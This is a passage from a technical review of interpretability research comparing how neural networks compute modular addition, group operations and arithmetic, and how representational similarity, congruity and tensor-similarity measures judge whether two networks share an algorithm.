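Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, which came later in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the methods, and most fit neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity and cites seven studies that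 found it. How often it appears therefore probably depends on the training conditions and on how strictly one defines a circle.

### Back to one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. To add 3 and 5 modulo 12, one can work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, the second allows 0, 4 and 8, and only 8 meets both.

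This doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime. According to the paper, networks instead use groups of numbers that are close together on one of their circles. On the ordinary circle modulo 12, one such group around 8 is 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. On the circle with steps of 150 degrees, the nearest neighbours of 8 are 1 and 3, so the group 1, 8 and 3 shares only 8 with the first group.

The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this pattern in MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention. They could also usually replace the units in the first layer with simple waves without lowering accuracy. These results are good evidence that the networks share an overall strategy. They are weaker evidence about the groups because, as the researchers acknowledge in the proof, any unit with a wave-shaped response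 picks out a group of this kind.

The paper compares its abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. It acknowledges that clock and pizza circuits may likewise compute the same features in very different ways. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a later paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues that shares several researchers with the first, concludes that clock and pizza transformers are not distinct even in the geometry of their hidden states.

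*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the details. The inputs to the MLP for each circle would lie on a ring if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if it had averaged the points. The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found a disc in both. A different design, which gives the MLP the two numbers side by side, produced the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. After repeating the analysis on hundreds of networks, the researchers concluded that the clock method does not occur naturally in practice.

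### Facts and levels of description

Part of this dispute is factual. In Zhong and colleagues' account, attention adds the angles before the MLP receives them, and the disc is strong evidence against that. It is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, who claimed only that attention and the MLP together add the angles.

But the two kinds of transformer still differ. If a network uses only the average of its two inputs, its output should stay the same when one input moves slightly and the other moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Zhong and colleagues in effect tested this by comparing how the output responds to a small change in each input. On their measure, where 1 means identical responses, the network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the one with normal attention scored 0.33, so the second network must use something besides the average.

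Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report evidence for the same conclusion. On a distance measure where zero means identical distributions, the two groups of networks differed by about 0.03 in the inputs that activate each unit most, but by 0.78 in the responses to small changes. They also found that, with normal attention, a few units in the first MLP layer respond directly to the sum of the inputs, because attention multiplies the inputs weakly.

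The figures from Nanda and colleagues also suggest that their model used more than a pure pizza method. If the values in its MLP had contained the full pizza factor, the clock formula could have explained only about 81% of the variance in those values, but it explained 93–98%. The results are consistent with one another if transformers with normal attention mostly average the two points, multiply them a little, and end up with scores close to those of the clock method.

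The rest of the dispute is about the level of description. Both kinds of network place the numbers on several circles and choose the answer on which the circles agree, so they share an algorithm at that level. They differ in how they combine the two points. This difference matters for predicting which sums will fail when only one circle is left, but not for predicting how many circles a network will need.

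Geometry alone may not settle such questions, because it can reflect a network's design more than what it has learned. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two designs that both add perfectly, using a measure based on how small changes to the weights affect the outputs. For addition modulo 5, one design scored 100 and the other 4, but networks with random weights had the same scores. Similarly, constant attention adds the two inputs regardless of training, so the disc in those networks mainly shows that the numbers were on a circle to begin with.

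An apparent difference can also disappear when researchers describe the inputs differently. Earlier work had found a mixture of all possible frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, whereas networks that add use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition on a circle. This relabelling is safer than a learned alignment map because researchers derive it from the mathematics of the task instead of fitting it to the network.

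### Shuffles as matrices or as positions

Modular addition is the simplest example of a class of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. Another example is shuffling five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output that single shuffle.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a general algorithm for such tasks. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Under their proposal, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock method is the special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

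In one network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores for all answers, and discarding the rest lowered the network's error. The embeddings contained almost nothing except these two representations. Networks trained from other random starting points often used different representations and learned them in a different order. The researchers therefore concluded that networks share general principles on this task but not specific circuits.

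Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every unit sorts shuffles into sets whose members share a property, such as moving the first card to the fifth position. Mathematicians call these sets cosets.

Suppose the question is whether two shuffles together move the first card to the fifth position. They do if the first shuffle moves the card to the position from which the second moves a card to the fifth. A unit can compare these positions by giving each of the five positions a different value (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) and subtracting the value for the second shuffle from the value for the first. The difference is zero only when the positions match. Because a unit also outputs zero when the difference is negative, the network needs another unit with all the signs reversed.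 There are 25 questions of this type, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and the answers identify which of the 120 shuffles results, without any matrix multiplication.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. Any value that depends only on where a shuffle moves the first card equals a constant plus a combination of entries from one of the representations that Chughtai and colleagues found, so one would expect traces of that representation in the weights on either account. The accounts differ in how they describe the way the network combines its inputs, and Stander and colleagues describe this more specifically. They also tested their description with causal experiments modelled on the work of Geiger and colleagues.

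### Explanations as proofs

One way to compare explanations of a network is to use each to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, then compare how much computation the proofs require and how high an accuracy they guarantee. For five cards, running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles establishes its exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation. For example, if a group of units always responds the same way to certain inputs, a proof can cover those inputs together. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it guarantees.

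*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to the shuffling task. Its explanation combines parts of both earlier accounts with a new observation that the networks are approximately equivariant in each input, meaning that changing one of the two shuffles in a certain way changes the scores in a corresponding way. For 45% of the networks, the resulting proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

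A proof is a stricter test than causal scrubbing, which only measures average performance. It has to cover every input, so errors in an explanation cannot cancel out. The integral account of the pizza method in *Modular addition without black-boxes* also led to bounds on the error, with work that grows only linearly.

However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. A cleverer argument might yield a better guarantee from the earlier explanations, and the networks without a strong guarantee may still work roughly as described. A successful proof also does not show that an explanation is unique, since two different explanations could each lead to a short proof. A proof that works for two networks is good evidence that they share the structure it relies on, but they may still differ in everything it ignores.

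### How language models add

Nobody has explained a language model's addition this completely. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 27 is at the same point as 7 and 17 on the circle that repeats every 10.

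To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a hidden state for the right one. The real hidden state raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. A version rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a version that kept the same number of directions without assuming a helix. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect.

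In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock method, but acknowledge that they don't know how the MLPs compute the third helix from the first two. The clock and pizza methods differ in that step, so their results are better evidence that the model represents numbers on circles than that it adds them by the clock method.

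In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue instead that these models have no single procedure for addition and rely on many simple rules in separate MLP units. One unit might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer ends up with the highest score.

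Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one estimates the sum while the other computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A 2026 search for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B produced only the false pass described earlier.

These accounts are largely compatible. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 is detecting one point on the circle that repeats every 10. A unit that responds to a range of answers could be using the straight line or the circle that repeats every 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important MLP units in GPT-J vary with these periods. The two pathways in Claude split the computation in a similar way, although nobody has shown that Claude represents numbers as a helix.

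They disagree about whether the separate units follow one general procedure. Suppose researchers turn the circle that repeats every 10 so that the first number appears to end in 8 instead of 7. If the model adds by rotation, the last digit of the answer should go up by one whatever the second number is, with 9 becoming 0. If the model relies on a set of rules, the last digit should change this way only for combinations that the rules cover.

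Researchers could also test whether a model's method is closer to clock or pizza. On the circle that repeats every 10, digits that differ by five are opposite each other and average to the centre, so a pizza method should give a weak signal for sums such as 32 + 47. They would first have to remove the circle that repeats every 5, where 2 and 7 are at the same point and their average is as far from the centre as possible.

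## Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. Researchers can also compare two networks without proposing an algorithm, usually by measuring how similar their hidden states are on the same inputs. But these similarity scores can be high for networks that compute different functions and low for networks that compute the same function. Two methods from 2026 are meant to compare the computations more directly, one by comparing many variants of each network and the other by calculating from the weights whether two networks compute the same function.

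### Two scores for hidden states

Comparing two networks' hidden states number by number doesn't work, because one network's states may be a rotated version of the other's or contain a different number of values. Similarity scores instead compare how the hidden states vary across a set of inputs. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out that cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning all make such comparisons, but use different names for them and often duplicate one another's work.

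Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed one of the most common scores, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), in 2019. To calculate it, run both networks on the same inputs, put the hidden states of one network in the rows of a table X and those of the other in a table Y, and subtract each column's average from that column. Then

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

For each pair of numbers, one from each network, the table XᵀY has an entry that measures how strongly the two vary together. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if rotating one set of hidden states and rescaling it uniformly gives the other. It is 0 if no number in one network varies linearly with any number in the other.

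For example, four inputs cover every combination of two features that are each 1 or −1. If one network's hidden state holds both features and the other's holds only the first, the entries of XᵀY are 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is √32 × 4, or about 22.6, so the score is about 0.71.

A nearest-neighbour score uses much less of this detail. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs with the closest hidden states in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. If k is 10 and three neighbours match on average, the score is 0.3. Stretching or bending the space of hidden states doesn't change the score as long as every input keeps the same neighbours.

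### Do capable networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used scores like these to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their hidden states converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model a set of images and the language model the matching captions. They found that more capable language models had hidden states more similar to those of vision models.

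Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger networks can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is the length of the hidden state. If two unrelated networks had hidden states made of d independent random numbers, their linear CKA on n inputs would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for d = 768 and 0.80 for d = 4,096. The numbers in real hidden states are correlated, which lowers this baseline, but it still rises with d. The nearest-neighbour score has a baseline of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this case, regardless of d.

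The number of layers can also affect the score. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. This gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer networks and 1,024 for two 32-layer networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which image, which destroys any real relationship. They repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and find the threshold t that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

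(score − t) / (1 − t)

or 0 if the original score is below t. With a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score remained about 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They find no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size, although a correlation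 of 0.45 is compatible with a weak one.

You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. They therefore designed a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each network, they build a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. For 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links.

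After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both the tree and the nearest neighbours, and both scores generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then made the lengths of shared links count as well. If a link has length a in one network and b in the other, after rescaling, it now counts for

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 and for 0.39 when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the scores fell on average to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees, and at τ = 0.01 to less than 6% for both. The formula guarantees some decrease. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter, both locally and globally.

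You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. The evidence for global convergence may be weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links are therefore local, which could help explain why the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

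Similar representations in a vision model and a language model are weak evidence that the two share an algorithm. The models take different inputs and give different outputs, so they don't even compute the same function. They might group the same scenes together because images and captions describe the same world, but arrive at those groupings in unrelated ways.

### Easy features dominate

Similarity scores can also mislead when networks perform the same task, because some features take up far more of the hidden state than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report an easy feature and a hard feature of lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned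 to report both perfectly, including on new inputs.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared an easy feature and a hard one in a network's last layer before the output. Both had the same role there, since the network only had to read each one off, yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the hidden states and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving.

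The gap exists partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. It also exists partly because a network can represent a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers allowed for this as well, the gap disappeared.

The imbalance affects any score that gives more weight to directions with more variance. The table shows linear CKA for some simple hypothetical networks in which the dominant feature has ten times the variance of the other.

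| One network's hidden state | The other network's hidden state | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, easy one dominant | Only the easy feature | 0.995 |
| Both features, easy one dominant | Only the hard feature | 0.10 |
| Both features, easy one dominant | Both features, hard one dominant | 0.20 |

The networks in the first row look almost identical, although one can do only half of what the other does. The networks in the last row hold exactly the same variables but look very different.

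Lampinen and colleagues found similar mismatches in trained networks. They used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether the distances between pairs of inputs fall in the same order in two networks. Networks that computed both an easy feature and a hard one looked much like networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

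The high scores are misleading as evidence of a shared computation, since the networks compute different functions. The low scores are harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues use "computation" to mean the function a network computes, but two networks can compute the same hard feature by different algorithms, and then a low score would be appropriate. For example, one network might compute XOR by checking for "at least one" and "not both", and another by checking for "only the first" and "only the second". Over the four possible inputs, the linear CKA between these two pairs of intermediate variables is 0.20. The last row of the table has the same score, but there the variables were identical and only their strengths differed, so the score alone can't distinguish a different algorithm from a different scale.

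Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although the bias can shrink or reverse for some combinations of design, training method and task. They suggest that this bias may help explain why very different AI models match brain recordings about equally well, since the easiest features could dominate in all the models. Their extreme example of hidden states that reveal little about a computation is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

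### Comparing sets of implementations

A raw similarity score is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how similar two networks with the same algorithm should be. Sun and Toneva create a reference point by comparing each network with variants of itself. They use sets of variants rather than single networks partly because many explanations can fit one network.

Equivalent interpretations have the same implementations, but real networks match only approximately, so Sun and Toneva measure how far apart the two interpretations' sets of implementations are. For each implementation in either set, they find the nearest implementation in the other set, and they take the largest of these gaps as the distance between the interpretations. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen limit, so a single implementation with no close counterpart is enough to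 rule out approximate equivalence.

Sun and Toneva show that this definition requires a fixed level of detail. Without one, any two networks that compute the same function would share an interpretation, because both fit the trivial description that maps each input to its answer. One could also build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their answers, and each original algorithm would be a valid description of it.

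Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Define the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts the hidden states of one from those of the other. Test both directions and use the larger error.
3. Check whether the two variants of network 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of network 2. If so, add 1 to a running total, s.
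4. Do the same with the networks reversed.
5. Repeat this n times and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the hidden states don't distinguish the two networks, a variant of network 1 is as likely to be closer to network 2 as to another variant of network 1, and each check succeeds about half the time. If they distinguish the networks perfectly, both checks always succeed. The table covers these cases and two others for n = 100.

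| Case | Successes for network 1 | Successes for network 2 | s/n | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly distinguishable | 75 | 75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully distinguishable | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lopsided case shows a weakness in the formula. It can arise when the variants of network 1 are nearly identical and those of network 2 are scattered widely around them, so that each variant of network 2 is closer to network 1 than to another variant of network 2. The two networks are then easy to tell apart, but their congruity is 1. Reporting the two success rates separately would make the problem visible.

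### Congruity on known algorithms

To test the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They used RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A "select" operation chooses which positions to read, as an attention head does, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions. Selecting the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30 and aggregating them gives 15. Other operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. A compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer.

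The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count occurs twice. In a three-number version, the list 3, 1, 2 gives the counts 2, 0, 1 and passes, while 1, 2, 2 gives 0, 1, 1 and fails.

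Compiled transformers contain little beyond what the program needs. Sun and Toneva therefore trained 100 ordinary networks for each algorithm, with two to six layers each. During training, they used interchange interventions to make each network follow the compiled version of its algorithm. All 600 networks got at least 96% of the answers right, so accuracy could not be used to tell which algorithm a network used.

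Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those four and the other two algorithms. The score therefore seems to reflect a shared first step as well as complete agreement between algorithms. Sun and Toneva don't say whether the 0.43 includes comparisons of an algorithm with itself. If it does, and those scores are close to 1, different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24.

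This is a more controlled test than comparing language models, because the networks for each algorithm varied widely in size and design. But the training method pushed all the networks for one algorithm to represent the same intermediate variables, which probably made their hidden states more alike. Networks that learn the same algorithm independently might be less similar.

### Congruity in GPT-2 and Pythia

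For language models, Sun and Toneva used the indirect object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names had swapped places. They then compared the hidden states on 200 sentences.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Two pairs across the families scored higher, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, might explain the higher scores, but they did not confirm this.

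The results agree with the earlier circuit studies but aren't fully independent of them, because those studies determined which heads Sun and Toneva could alter. Researchers don't have to name the algorithm to use the method, but they do have to know which parts of the network carry it out. Sun and Toneva reply that one only has to find components that are individually unimportant, which is much easier than finding the smallest possible circuit. This approach can fail when two heads are redundant, because removing either one alone has no effect but removing both does.

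The families differ in their designs and training data as well as their circuits. Similar designs and training data could make the hidden states of models in the same family alike even if their algorithms differed. Another of Sun and Toneva's experiments suggests that such background similarity matters. They compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with a very different task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The congruity was 0.48, higher than the average within the sorting group. Both sets of hidden states came from the same model, which may account for much of that congruity. Sun and Toneva emphasise that congruity with the labelling task varied by kind of token. It was higher for predictions of closing brackets and of punctuation at the end of a sentence, as one would expect if these depend mostly on grammar.

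Sun and Toneva also prove that hidden states constrain interpretations only up to a point. Let r be the distance between two networks' hidden states, and let κ1 and κ2 (kappa) be the largest distances between two implementations of the first and second interpretation. Then

distance between interpretations ≤ κ1 + κ2 + r + error terms

where the error terms cover, for example, differences between the networks' outputs. Even if the hidden states are identical and r is 0, the interpretations may be far apart when κ1 or κ2 is large. This happens when a description is so loose that very different networks fit it. In the other direction, a large enough r does show that the interpretations differ, after allowing for errors and for how strongly small changes in the circuit affect the hidden states. Both results rest on assumptions about the networks, including that a linear map can approximately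 recover the output from the hidden state at every layer, and the hidden state from the output.

### An exact test for the same function

Researchers usually compare the outputs of two networks on a sample of inputs, so they can miss differences that appear only on unusual ones. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, May 2026) describes tensor similarity, which avoids sampling because it is calculated from the weights alone. It works only for networks with a special design.

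An ordinary MLP applies a non-linear function to each of its units, for instance by setting negative values to zero. The special design replaces this with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of the input x:

output = D(Lx × Rx)

Here L, R and D are tables of weights, and × multiplies two lists number by number. Attention similarly multiplies two linear attention patterns. The whole network is then a polynomial, and its coefficients determine its output for every input.

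Different weights can give the same polynomial. One layer might calculate 2xy as (2x)(y), and another as xy + yx. We can list each layer's coefficients in a table, with rows for the left factor and columns for the right. The first layer's table has a single entry of 2 and the second's has two entries of 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Averaging each entry with its mirror image makes the tables identical, which raises the similarity to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues generalise this to deeper networks, where they calculate the similarity layer by layer because the full list of coefficients would be too long. They also weight the coefficients so that the similarity reflects how closely the two networks' outputs agree on average over normally distributed inputs.

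Unlike any of the scores for hidden states, the measure is guaranteed to equal 1 if and only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input.

To test whether the measure detects hidden changes, they trained a network to read digits in photographs of house numbers, then trained it further to add a backdoor. In 10% of the new training images, they added a small black diamond and changed the label to 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with a diamond, but its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the change. They then compared two groups of saved versions of the network, one from before the backdoor was added and one from after. The table shows how much the average similarity within each group exceeded the average similarity between the groups. A higher number means the measure detected the change more clearly.

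| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it required knowing about the diamond beforehand. Tensor similarity needed no images and showed which output had changed. In a network that learned modular addition, it showed that the weights kept reorganising after the network began getting new sums right. It also separated stages in the training of a two-layer language model more clearly than the other measures did.

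Tensor similarity can guarantee only that two networks compute the same function, which is the loosest criterion for sameness, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as a way to verify that the networks have identical internal logic. For example, a bilinear layer could calculate (x + y)² by adding x and y and squaring the sum, or by calculating x², 2xy and y² separately and adding them. Only the first method has x + y as an intermediate variable, but the tensor similarity between the two is exactly 1, as it is for any two algorithms that compute the same function.

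A score below 1 proves that the functions differ, but random numbers from a normal distribution look nothing like photographs, so two networks could agree on every realistic image and still have a low score. The main experiments compare versions of a network saved at different points in training. They show that the measure can track changes, but they are weaker evidence of how useful it would be for networks that learned the same task independently.

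Researchers can't apply the measure to most current language models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, because these models lack the bilinear design. According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones, which would make them practical for experiments even if they don't replace standard models. Applying the measure to parts of a network could also provide evidence about algorithms. If each layer of one network computed the same function as the corresponding layer of another, up to scale, the networks would match in their intermediate values as well as in their answers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose comparing individual paths through a network as a next step, but their experiments so far show more clearly that a function has changed than which components changed it.

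## The same mechanism across tasks, languages and model families

Comparing two separate networks requires some way of matching their hidden states. Within one network no matching is needed, because the fifth head in layer 18 is the same head whether the prompt is in English or Russian. Researchers can therefore test whether a model reuses a mechanism by counting the components that matter in both tasks or both languages. They can also take something that controls the model's behaviour in one setting, such as a direction in the hidden state, and check whether it has the same effect in another. The two methods often disagree, and the second usually provides better evidence about the computation.

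### From names to colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the model might read about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then have to give the pencil's colour. In both tasks, the model has to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

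The two circuits contain 32 attention heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. The circuits differ mainly in how they guide the mover heads that copy the answer. The name circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit uses three "content gatherer" heads to pass on which object the question is about.

The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and the model got only 49.6% of the answers right. When the researchers forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and redirecting it alone raised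 accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and later mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads works in both tasks, even though the model uses it poorly in the colour task.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues analysed two less similar tasks, choosing a later year and naming a country's capital. Only 17–25% of the components in those circuits also belonged to the name or colour circuits, so 78% is high for this model. The overlap was smaller in larger models. Among the ten most important heads for each of the two original tasks, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task, so comparing only the top ten heads missed a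 similarity in what the heads do.

### The choice of unit

Automated searches for circuits allow larger comparisons, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and exam questions. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either.

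The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, counted in attention heads and whole MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Much of the overlap therefore seems to consist of components that the model needs for almost everything, especially MLPs, and may not show that the model solves the tasks in similar ways.

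Circuits made of individual MLP units gave the opposite result. They overlapped only between closely related tasks, and removing one mainly harmed the task it came from. But the units also varied between examples of the same task. Units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example.

The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap that one of those methods found between different tasks. A figure such as 78% is therefore hard to interpret without comparable figures for unrelated tasks and from a second search method.

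### Verb endings in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for reuse across languages in six models from five families. Their prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model should continue with "speaks". They also ran a matching prompt with a different subject, such as "I", and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the "he" run into this second run. They measured how much each copy restored the ending that goes with "he". Repeating this for every head gave a map of which heads matter, and they correlated the maps for different languages within each model.

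Across the languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. This means that one map accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other, so the sharing is partial. The correlation was positive for every kind of change tested, from 0.50 for switching from "they" to "we" to 0.69 for switching from "I" to "you". In a version of the BLOOM model with earlier training checkpoints, the correlation tended to increase during training.

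The maps for these languages were much less similar to those for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs do not change with the subject in the tested sentences. English is in between, since it adds a verb ending only after subjects such as "he" or "she". In all six models, the English maps resembled those for the conjugating languages more when the prompt required this ending. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether two languages require the same grammatical operation.

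The low similarity may also be due to noise. If the verb stays the same whatever the subject, copying a head's output can restore little, so the map may be mostly noise. Noisy maps correlate poorly with any other map, even if the model processes the subject in the same way. This could explain part of the gap for Swedish and for English phrases such as "you speak". It can't explain the positive correlations among languages whose verb endings change with the subject, so those correlations are the firmer result.

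Gidi and colleagues also checked whether heads that matter in two languages attend to the same parts of the prompt. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt, and found an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. With only three categories, high similarity is easy to get. The average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the researchers regard as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Averages are smoother than individual heads, but the comparison suggests that 0.93 is weak evidence that the heads perform the same function.

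### Within and across model families

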